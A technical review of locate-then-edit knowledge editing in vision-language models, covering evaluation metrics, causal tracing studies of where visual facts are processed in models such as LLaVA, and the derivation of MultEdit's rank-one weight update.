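# Reliability of locate-then-edit changes to facts and concepts in vision-language models

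## Vision-language models and what counts as a successful edit

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained neural network answers on one chosen point while leaving everything else as it was. Locate-then-edit methods look for the internal components that carry a piece of knowledge, then rewrite only those components. Researchers first developed these methods for text-only language models, where a typical edit replaces a single fact about a person or place. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A VLM can misidentify the person in a photograph or get facts about that person wrong, and the two errors may come from different parts of the network.

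People edit models mostly because facts go out of date, models misidentify things, and retraining a large model to fix a few answers is expensive. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also cites safety, policy and privacy requirements.

### From a photograph to an answer

A typical VLM processes an image and a question about it through three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. For example, the input might be a photograph of the footballer Lionel Messi and the question "Who is the person in this picture?"

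The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many editing studies use, has the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). The 14 is the width of a patch in pixels, so a square photograph 336 pixels wide becomes a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 vectors.

The projector, usually a small network of one or two layers, maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. Some projectors also shorten the sequence. In Qwen3-VL, a more recent open model, a two-layer network compresses each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one vector (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The projector's output vectors are called visual tokens. They enter the language model's input exactly as word vectors do, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes for the older Qwen2.5-VL. The language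 model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, adding each new token to the input before writing the next.

The language model is a stack of near-identical layers. Every position in the sequence, whether it holds a visual token or a piece of the question, has a running vector, and each layer adds to that vector twice. The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. For a given position, attention computes a weight for each position it can read from, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. Information about Messi's face can reach the last position of the question, where the model picks the first word of its answer, only through attention. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on each position separately.

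Much of the editing literature treats these MLP layers as memories. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, write the layer as

$$o = \mathrm{Act}(qW_K + b_K), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(q) = oW_V + b_V$$

where $q$ is the vector at one position, $b_K$ and $b_V$ are constant offsets, and Act is a simple non-linear function. Each column of the first matrix, $W_K$, is a pattern, and each entry of $o$ measures how strongly $q$ matches one pattern. The second matrix, $W_V$, holds one stored vector per pattern, and the layer returns the sum of those vectors weighted by the matches. It works like a lookup table with soft matching. The table is large: in the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL that Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, edited, the second matrix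 turns 9,728 numbers into 2,560. That is about 25 million weights, in each of 36 layers.

One can write any two-layer network this way, including the projector, so the algebra alone does little to show that facts are stored in these tables. Showing that requires experiments. For text models, much of the support came from causal tracing, which corrupts an input and then restores internal activations piece by piece to see which ones bring back the original answer. In locate-then-edit methods, "key" and "value" also have slightly different meanings than they do for Pan and colleagues. The key is the whole vector that enters the second matrix, and the value is the whole vector that leaves it. Editing a fact then means making one particular key produce a new value.

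Some newer models feed image features into the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL, for example, uses a mechanism called DeepStack, which takes features from several depths of the vision encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine released models with this kind of design and distinguishes three implementations. In the original DeepStack, the later inputs are extra crops at higher resolution. In Qwen3-VL, they keep the same grid and number of tokens but come from other encoder depths through separate mergers. An edit to the main projector may therefore leave the other image inputs unchanged.

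### Who is in the picture, and what is true of them

Suppose the model sees Messi's photograph and, when somebody asks which club the man plays for, answers "Liverpool". There are two ways to arrive at that mistake. The model may have taken Messi for Alexis Mac Allister, who does play for Liverpool. Or it may have identified Messi correctly and hold a wrong fact about Messi's club. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, call the first error misrecognition and the second misreading, and split the knowledge behind an answer accordingly:

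$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)$$

The pair $(i, e)$ is an image-entity binding, which links image $i$ to the entity $e$ it shows. The triple $(s, r, o)$ is an entity-entity relation, a fact such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). When $e$ and $s$ are the same entity, joining the pair and the triple gives the visual question and its answer.

The split matters because a correct answer does not show which half an edit changed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister, and an editor can make it answer "Inter Miami" by installing the false fact that Mac Allister plays there. The edit corrects the answer but leaves the model's knowledge worse than before. Text-only editing nearly always targets relations. The mainstream VLM setting targets bindings, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a method taken from text models has to make a different kind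 of change.

Bindings are of two kinds, named entities and visual concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge is a named entity, a single object, so an edit has to hold when the viewpoint, light or season changes. The nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, is a visual concept, so an edit has to carry over to other nadaswarams of different makes in different settings. Concept edits therefore have to generalize further. Nikandrou and colleagues measured how alike the edited picture and its test picture are by the cosine similarity of their encodings, where 1 means the same direction. The mean was 0.76 in their concept benchmark, CulturalBind, and 0.85 in two benchmarks of named entities.

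### Measuring an edit

*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides a running example, in which a model is edited to identify Messi in a photograph as Cristiano Ronaldo. The edit is deliberately false. Counterfactual targets let researchers use the same edits on every model, regardless of what each has already learned, but they can make the correct answers to related questions unclear. Nikandrou and colleagues observe that once photographs of a nadaswaram are labelled "oboe", nobody can say what the model should answer for a real oboe. Their own edits correct mistakes that the model actually makes.

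Write $f(i, q; \theta)$ for the answer of a model with weights $\theta$ to image $i$ and question $q$, and $\theta'$ for the weights after the edit. (For methods that leave the weights alone, $\theta'$ stands for the modified system as a whole.) The edit itself consists of an image $i_e$, a question $q_e$ and a target answer $y'$. Each measure is the average, over many test cases, of an indicator that equals 1 when a condition holds and 0 when it fails:

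$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{condition}\}\right]$$

| Measure | Test in the running example | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit success | The edited photograph, "Who is the person in this picture?" Target: Ronaldo | $f(i_e, q_e; \theta') = y'$ |
| Text generality | The same photograph, "What is this footballer called?" Target: Ronaldo | $f(i_e, q_r; \theta') = y'$ |
| Image generality | Another photograph of Messi, original question. Target: Ronaldo | $f(i_r, q_e; \theta') = y'$ |
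| Text locality | No image, "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" Same answer as before | $f(q_u; \theta') = f(q_u; \theta)$ |
| Image locality | A photograph of Kylian Mbappé, "Who is this?" Same answer as before | $f(i_u, q_u; \theta') = f(i_u, q_u; \theta)$ |
| Portability | The edited photograph, "In which country does this man play club football?" Target: Saudi Arabia | $f(i_e, q_p; \theta') = y_p$ |

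The subscript $r$ marks a rephrased question or an alternative image, $u$ marks an unrelated question or image, and $p$ marks a question that builds on the edit, with $y_p$ as its answer. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) adapted the first five measures from text editing for their MMEdit benchmark. Huang and colleagues added portability.

Papers use the same names for these metrics but often differ in how they define them. Cheng and colleagues measure generality as agreement between the edited model's answers to the rephrased and original inputs. Read literally, this definition counts a failed edit as a success if the model gives the same wrong answer to both. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the answer to the rephrased input with the target answer, as in the table. Locality measures whether answers stay the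 same, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as preserved knowledge. *ReasonEdit* avoids this by testing locality only on questions that the model answered correctly before the edit.

The choice of test images matters at least as much. To test image generality, Cheng and colleagues generated new pictures from captions with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but these can differ from what the original showed. Huang and colleagues used real photographs of the same entity and checked the pairs by hand. To test image locality, they chose unrelated pictures that look like the edited one, which is a far harder test than using random pictures. An image-locality score therefore means little unless the reader knows how similar the unrelated images were to the edited one.

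The definition of portability varies most. Huang and colleagues ask questions one step away from the edit, as in the Saudi Arabia example, and also propose longer chains of facts. Nikandrou and colleagues test image portability and text portability separately. For image portability, they ask an encyclopedic question about the pictured thing, such as where people play "this wind instrument" at weddings. For text portability, they ask without an image what a nadaswaram looks like, to see whether learning to recognise the instrument has improved the model's ability to describe it. Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, consistency, to test whether an edit to one half of the knowledge is reflected in the combined answer.

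### The editors that serve as comparisons

Studies usually compare locate-then-edit methods with some of the following six methods, none of which starts by searching for where the model stores the fact.

- Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit example, normally in one chosen part such as the last language-model layer or the projector.
- MEND trains a helper network in advance, which converts the raw fine-tuning gradient of a new edit into a more careful weight change.
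- SERAC stores edits in an external memory, and a classifier sends any question that seems to concern one of them to a second, smaller model.
- IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, together with similar worked examples.
- GRACE stores a replacement activation for each edit and swaps it in when the model's internal state comes very close to the stored one.
- WISE keeps an edited copy of an MLP matrix beside the original and routes each input to one or the other.

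Only fine-tuning and MEND overwrite the model's own weights. Gu, Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction between parameter-modifying and parameter-preserving methods in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), and they classify ROME, the best-known locate-then-edit method for text models, as parameter-modifying.

### Two ways of marking an answer

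The conditions in the table say that the answer must equal the target, and leave open how anyone obtains the answer. In free generation (autoregressive decoding) the model writes by itself, and each token depends on the tokens it has already written. In teacher forcing, the scorer feeds in the correct answer as it goes. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) sets the two side by side. With $x$ for the input, $y^*$ for the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ for the model's own output, the prediction of token $j$ amounts to

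$$\text{teacher forcing: } \hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x, y^*_{<j}) \qquad \text{free generation: } \hat{y}_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

Under teacher forcing, an edit is usually scored by the share of target tokens the model predicts correctly. Suppose the target is "Cristiano Ronaldo", with one token per name, but the edit has failed completely and the model would still answer "Lionel Messi". The model predicts "Lionel" as the first token, which is marked wrong. The scorer then supplies "Cristiano" anyway, and almost any language model will predict "Ronaldo" next, so the failed edit scores 50%.

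Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this kind of marking flatters edits, in text-only models. They ran six editors on three models and three sets of questions. Under the customary marking, average edit success was about 96% on every set. Under realistic marking it fell to between 39% and 56%. Realistic marking changes four things at once: an instruction precedes the question, the model generates freely, another language model judges the answer, and the edited model decides for itself when to stop. Controlled tests on one model, Llama-3-8b, with 3,000 questions make it possible to add the changes one at a time:

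| Marking (edit success, %) | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customary: teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| … with an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| … and free generation, cut at the target's length | 80.0 | 85.1 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| … and a language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
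| … and no cut: the model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Teacher forcing in the strict sense accounts for 8 of the 43 points that ROME loses. Teacher forcing also cuts the answer off at the length of the target, and removing that cutoff accounts for the largest loss, 23 points. Some of the failures that appear after the cutoff are fairly harmless. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then kept repeating the name, which shows a problem with stopping more than with the fact. Others are real errors, as when a model gave the right date for April Fools' Day and then contradicted it. GRACE fails much earlier, because an instruction in front of the question is enough to move the internal state away from the stored one, and the edit is mostly no longer applied.

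A teacher-forced comparison between methods can still be sound when the scores are inflated, though the GRACE column is a reason not to assume so. *KLOD* (2026), a study of a newer editor for text models, repeated part of its evaluation with free generation on 500 cases after 3,000 edits, and its main conclusions held.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. A judge model scores only the text of an answer, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) objects that this score cannot show whether the edit replaced the old knowledge or merely covered it. Qiu and colleagues score by the most probable option in a multiple-choice list, which gives stable results but shows the model the right answer among the options. Nikandrou and colleagues test what models know before any edit by having a judge model score freely generated answers. They checked the judge against human scores on 150 answers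 and found a weighted kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Wu and colleagues ran their edit-success test on unedited VLMs, with counterfactual targets that the models had no reason to produce. LLaVA-1.5 scored 32.4%, MiniGPT-4 29.4% and Qwen-VL 25.4%. The most likely explanation is that the test gives partial credit for easy tokens. If that is right, an edit-success score of around 30% on this test is the baseline for an unedited model.

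## Finding where a visual fact is processed

An edit to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 could change weights in the vision encoder, the projector or any of the language model's 32 layers. Researchers mostly narrow down these edit sites with causal tracing, which was first used on text-only models.

### Tracing a fact in a text model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing of facts together with the ROME editor. They ran GPT-2 XL, a text model from 2019, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right next word is "Seattle". A trace takes three kinds of run:

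1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors. The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one stored activation back, at one position and one layer. The model then computes the rest from there.

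With $o$ for the correct answer, two differences summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o) \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect measures how much damage the noise does, and the indirect effect how much of it a single activation repairs. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
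| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | |
| Restored at "Needle", layer 15 | 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 |
| Restored at "in", layer 15 | 0.12 | 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 |

The total effect is 0.70, so restoring the activation at "Needle" recovers half of what was lost to the noise, while restoring the one at "in" recovers almost nothing. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where the information passes.

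Real effects are smaller. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The best early restoration was at the last token of the subject in layer 15, and it recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also found a second site in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model's next word is predicted from there.

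Restoring an activation can help because it already contains the fact, or because it contains the subject's identity, which later layers use to look up the fact. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while holding the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Activations from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept nearly all of it. So the MLPs in between seem to look up the fact. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which would make the exact layer less important than the region.

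### The first traces with an image

A year later, *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first tracing tool for a vision-language model. The tool works on BLIP, an older model without visual tokens. BLIP's question encoder receives image information through separate cross-attention layers, and a decoder then generates the answer. Palit and colleagues added noise to all 577 vectors that represent the image and asked about colours, the type of question BLIP answered best. They divided the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 1 means full recovery.

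Restoring an activation helped only in the final layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that the image may not matter until the end, or that the last layers may override whatever came before. BLIP's design makes the second explanation more likely, because cross-attention feeds the image in at every layer, so the later layers still read the noisy image after an early restoration. The result is also weak evidence about where facts are stored, because colour questions need no stored knowledge about an entity.

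Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied how LLaVA answers factual questions. They tried the original method first, but no location stood out, even when they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The noise usually covers fewer than five tokens in a text model, but in LLaVA it had to cover 576 visual tokens as well as the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". Restoring one position then repairs only one of nearly 600 damaged positions, and attention keeps bringing in noise from the others.

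Their replacement, MultimodalCausalTrace, leaves the image unchanged and corrupts the question. For example, a photograph of the Space Needle is paired with the question "Which city is this building located in?" In the corrupted run, "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building", so the question can be answered without the photograph, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. Basu and colleagues then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer or a small window of layers at a time.

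The strongest effects came from MLPs very early in the language model, at the position of the phrase that refers to the picture. Basu and colleagues also traced Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's language backbone, on text versions of the same questions. Layers 1–4 mattered in LLaVA and layers 4–7 in Vicuna. Restoring a single layer was enough in LLaVA, while Vicuna needed a window of at least five. A multimodal version of Phi-2, a smaller language model, also showed effects in early layers. Questions with a second condition, such as naming a film that the pictured director made in 2006, drew on a wider range of early and middle layers.

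Basu and colleagues also measured how much information attention moves between positions. In the first layer, attention moved the most information to the phrase from visual tokens 540 to 576, roughly the last 36. In layers 16 and 17, it moved information from the phrase to the end of the question. These measurements were made without corrupting or restoring anything, so they are weaker evidence than a trace. The flow in layers 16 and 17 predicted whether LLaVA would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.63 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.76 for the model's own confidence.

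Swapping the words solves the noise problem, but it leaves the photograph intact in both runs, so a restored activation only has to undo the words "Taj Mahal" and never has to recover anything the image contributed. The text backbone looks up facts about a named subject in its early MLP layers, so restoring those layers may work partly because it removes whatever they had retrieved about the Taj Mahal. In that case, the model uses layers 1–4 to determine which subject the question is about, and the city of the Space Needle could be stored elsewhere. Basu and colleagues take the result as evidence of storage, and they support this interpretation with MultEdit, an editor that changes the answer by rewriting one of these early layers.

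### Scoring single neurons

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for individual neurons, which are more precise locations than layers. If an MLP is viewed as a lookup table, a neuron is one pattern together with its stored vector.

Their score follows from the way a language model picks its next token. The running vector at the last position is a sum of everything the layers have added to it. The model compares that sum with a vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the best match wins. Because the comparison is a dot product, it splits into one term per addition, and each MLP's addition splits further into one term per neuron:

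$$s^{l}_{i,t} = o^{l}_{i}\,\left(u_t \cdot w^{l}_{i}\right)$$

Here $o^l_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ in layer $l$ fires at the last position, and $w^l_i$ is its stored vector. A neuron scores high for "church" if it fires strongly and its stored vector points towards the word "church". One run of the model, without corruption or restoration, gives the scores of all neurons.

Pan, Cao and colleagues applied this to captions that LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two VLMs from 2023, wrote for 1,000 images. In a picture of a snow-covered church, LLaVA's top neuron for "church" was in layer 31, and the words its stored vector promoted most strongly were "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". To test whether such neurons matter, they added noise to the stored vectors of the top five neurons for a noun. In one caption of a tree against the sky, disturbing the neurons for "leaves" removed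 that word and left a fairly fluent sentence, but disturbing those for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish. Disturbing five random neurons made no difference.

Most high-scoring neurons were in the upper layers, but the score favours those layers because it counts only what a neuron adds directly to the final choice of word. A neuron in layer 3 that helps to recognise a steeple acts through the layers above it, and the score omits this indirect effect. The derivation also leaves out everything attention adds. The method is therefore good at finding neurons that help the model output "church", but these may not be the ones that recognised the building. It also scores only the first token of a noun, which is a limitation for names of people and places.

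### Changing one thing in the picture

Besides covering too many tokens, noise produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a model's behaviour on those inputs may not reveal much about its normal processing. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) therefore replaced noise with pairs of natural images that differ in one concept, although the backgrounds in such pairs usually differ too.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edited the image itself. For a question such as "Is the object red?", GPT-4o proposed a change, such as red to green, a segmentation tool outlined the object, and an image editor repainted only that region. They checked the results by hand, discarded about 10%, and kept only the questions where the change made the model's correct answer wrong. The corrupted run used the repainted image.

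Wang and colleagues traced LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP this way, sampling from 12,647 yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. Visual tokens mattered most in roughly the first five layers. The models combined information from the image and the question in layers 6–15, earlier for objects than for attributes and relations. At the last position of the question, the most influential attention layer in LLaVA was 16 and the most influential MLP layer was 18. When the researchers translated the activations into words, attention layers gave clues such as "woman" and "ski", and MLP layers gave the answer, "yes" or "no".

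Wang and colleagues also tested attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They replaced one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Some heads made the correct answer less likely, and removing the ten worst for each question type raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%. Removing ten random heads barely changed it (84.6%). The harmful heads often attended to distracting background. The helpful heads differed between objects, attributes and relations, so even plain visual content was not all processed in one place.

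V-SEAM is limited as a guide to knowledge editing because it asks about things visible in the picture, such as whether an object is red. It does not test facts the model must recall, such as who a person is or where a building stands. Its traces therefore show where the model uses visible evidence, but not the next step of recalling a fact about that evidence.

### Inside the vision encoder

All the traces so far covered the part of the model that produces the answer. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) traced the vision encoder instead, to test whether the important tokens are the ones that cover the relevant object. They began with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. They corrupted the image, restored one token at one layer, and measured what share of the lost score came back. They compared that share with the overlap between the token's patch and a box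 drawn around the object.

Across 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062, close to zero. In five larger VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, whether the researchers blurred the image or corrupted it with a diffusion process. Some tokens had large effects, but they were not reliably the ones on the object.

The overlap measure probably makes the mismatch look worse than it is. Kumar S and colleagues divide the area shared by patch and box by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty patches in size scores only 0.05. Their example of an important token with little overlap scores 0.049, so it could be in the middle of the object. But other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, and the measure does not exaggerate the mismatch for those. The study is also at an early stage, with a wider set of encoders still to come.

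The basic result is still plausible, because attention inside the encoder mixes information between patches. By the upper layers, the vector at a given place in the grid may no longer describe that place. The last 36 visual tokens in LLaVA fit this explanation well. In a 24 by 24 grid read row by row, they are the bottom row and a half of the picture, where the main subject of a photograph seldom appears. Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens summarise the image, but did not test this.

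### Several traces of one model

Three more groups traced visual facts through the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, each with a different intervention. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked the model to name the entity in an image. At a chosen layer, they replaced the image's visual tokens with those from an image of another entity. If the model still gives the original name, information about the entity's identity has already moved to other token positions by that layer.

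Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) returned to noise in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, but added it to the image before encoding. They restored a whole group of positions together, such as all visual tokens on the object, which is probably why noise worked for them and not for Basu and colleagues, who restored single positions. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) added noise to the visual tokens and used gradients to estimate the effect of every attention and MLP layer.

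| Study | What the intervention changes | Question | Where the effect appears in LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basu and colleagues | The words "this building" | A fact about the pictured entity | MLP layers 1–4, at the phrase |
| Cohen and colleagues | All visual tokens, swapped for another entity's | The entity's name | Identity has left the visual tokens by about layer 20 |
| Wang and colleagues | One region of the image | Yes/no on visible content | Last position: attention layer 16, MLP layer 18 |
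| Li and colleagues | The whole image, with noise | Yes/no on whether an object is present | Last position: attention, around layer 15 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | All visual tokens, with noise | A fact about the pictured entity | Last position: middle to late layers only |

The studies agree fairly well that attention brings visual information to the last position in the middle layers, but they disagree about the role of the early MLPs. Basu and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues both asked models for facts about pictured entities, but only Basu's group found that the early MLPs were involved. The most likely reason is that Basu's group corrupted the words in the prompt, while Venhoff's group corrupted the image.

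Venhoff and colleagues attribute the missing early site to timing. LLaVA's language backbone looks up facts in early MLP layers, but LLaVA recognises what is in an image only in the middle layers, after that lookup. To test this, they took questions that the backbone answered correctly from the entity's name but LLaVA got wrong from the image, and copied the backbone's early MLP outputs into LLaVA. This recovered an average of 35% of the accuracy gap in three LLaVA-type models. Copying the same outputs to random positions recovered 16%, so a good part of the gain did not depend on copying them to the right positions.

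In two newer models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Venhoff and colleagues instead found both an early and a late site, much as in text models. These models had far more multimodal training, and simple classifiers could identify the pictured object from their earliest layers. An edit site found in LLaVA is therefore a poor guide to where to edit a Qwen model.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, applying it to all visual tokens in four model families, including Qwen3-VL. The study measures effects in logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities, so its effect sizes are not directly comparable with those of Meng and colleagues.

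### The same fact in other words

The layer to which a fact is traced can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the method and model stay the same. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for exploring traces and edits, and uses it to trace single facts in GPT-2 XL. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". For the fact of where the Space Needle is, the layer varied between 18 and 14.

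These are a few hand-picked cases, and Benz and colleagues say a firm conclusion would need a larger study. Still, their traces tended to land in the same region of the model. That fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it is a problem for an editing method that must target exactly one layer. Benz and colleagues also cite earlier work that found little relation between the layer that tracing identifies and the best layer to edit.

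Larger-scale evidence on single neurons also comes from text models. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) took facts with several wordings each, found the most important neurons for every wording, and measured what share of all these neurons appeared for more than one wording. In LLaMA3-8b, three methods for finding neurons all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, and the average share for these facts was about 3%. The cutoff between consistent and inconsistent is a choice, but even the consistent facts averaged only 16% to 19%.

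Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied more to the query than to the fact, and that attention selects which neurons to use. They call this query localization. In practice, when they erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of only 0.04 out of 1. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

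In a VLM, a second photograph of the same thing can have the same effect as a rewording. Pan, Cao and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for a noun across five images containing it. All five images shared a little over 20 of these neurons in LLaVA and usually more than 40 in InstructBLIP. An older gradient-based method found fewer shared neurons, mostly under 10 in LLaVA. Requiring a neuron to appear in all five lists is a strict test. Still, if an editor picks neurons from a single photograph, most of them will be missing from the top 100 for at least one of the other four.

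## Rewriting the weights at the chosen place

After choosing a layer, an editor must calculate new weights for it. Editors usually change the second matrix of an MLP layer, which turns keys into values. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) still describes this as the mainstream approach for text models, usually applied to early MLP layers. MultEdit, the editor by Basu and colleagues, applies the same approach to VLMs, and its formula can be derived in a few lines.

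### Choosing a key and a value

Suppose LLaVA sees the Space Needle and gives the wrong city when somebody asks "Which city is this building located in?" MultEdit corrects the answer in three steps:

1. It runs the model once on the photograph and the question, and records the vector that enters the second matrix at "building", the last token of the phrase that refers to the picture. This vector is the key, $k$.
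2. It searches for a value, $z$. It replaces the matrix's output at that position with a trial vector and improves the vector by gradient descent until "Seattle" becomes a likely answer. The weights stay fixed during the search.
3. It changes the matrix so that $k$ now produces something very close to $z$.

The position and the layer come from MultimodalCausalTrace, which pointed to early MLP layers at that phrase. Among layers 0 to 5, Basu and colleagues got the best results from layer 2.

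ROME has more safeguards than MultEdit in the first two steps. To get a key for a text model, Meng and colleagues average the keys from 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, so the result depends less on the words before the name. Their search for a value also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", which helps preserve the model's other information about the subject. MultEdit takes its key from a single photograph and question, and its search rewards only the target answer.

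### Solving for the new matrix

Write $W'$ for the old matrix and $W$ for the new one. MultEdit chooses the $W$ that minimises

$$\|Wk - z\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

The left term is small when the new matrix maps $k$ to $z$, and the right term is small when the weights stay close to their old values. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

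$$(Wk - z)\,k^\top + \lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Substituting $W = W' + \Delta$ and collecting the terms in $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta\,(kk^\top + \lambda I) = (z - W'k)\,k^\top$$

Multiplying $k^\top$ by the bracket on the left only rescales it, since $k^\top(kk^\top + \lambda I) = (\|k\|^2 + \lambda)\,k^\top$. The solution is therefore

$$W = W' + \frac{(z - W'k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}$$

The vector $z - W'k$ is the difference between the target value and the value the old matrix returns. Basu and colleagues write the same solution with a matrix inverse and note that an ordinary CPU can compute it once the key and value are known.

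The edit is local in that it changes only one matrix, but it can change every weight in that matrix. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, an edit of this form could alter all 25 million weights of the matrix, although 12,288 numbers (one row and one column) would fully describe the change.

### One overlap controls both spread and damage

Now give the edited layer a different input, with key $k'$. Its output moves by

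$$Wk' - W'k' = (z - W'k)\,\frac{k \cdot k'}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}$$

The edit shifts every input along the same direction, towards the new answer or away from it, and the dot product $k \cdot k'$ determines how far. The editor wants a large shift when $k'$ comes from another photograph of the Space Needle, but the same shift is damage when $k'$ comes from a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, which the edit should not affect.

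Here is an example with keys of length 1 and made-up overlaps. The last two columns give the shift as a fraction of the gap $z - W'k$:

| Input | Overlap $k \cdot k'$ | Shift, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Shift, $\lambda = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The edited photograph and question | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| An input with a similar key | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| An input with a less similar key | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

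These numbers are calculated from the algebra of one layer, not measured. The later layers process the shift non-linearly, so moving 0.73 of the way might change the answer or might have no visible effect.

Raising $\lambda$ shrinks all the shifts in the same proportion, so it cannot make the edit spread more to the right inputs and less to the wrong ones. To do that, an editor has to change the keys or how it measures their overlap.

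Two different questions about the same photograph can have an overlap of exactly 1. Language models process text from left to right, so in "This building is located in which city?" the vector at "building" cannot depend on the words after it. "This building is owned by whom?" therefore produces the same key and receives the full shift. Whether the model still gives the right owner depends on $z$, and MultEdit does not constrain $z$ to preserve that answer.

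Text models have a similar problem. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested pairs of edits on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter text model. When both edits concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit still held after the second much less often than when the subjects differed.

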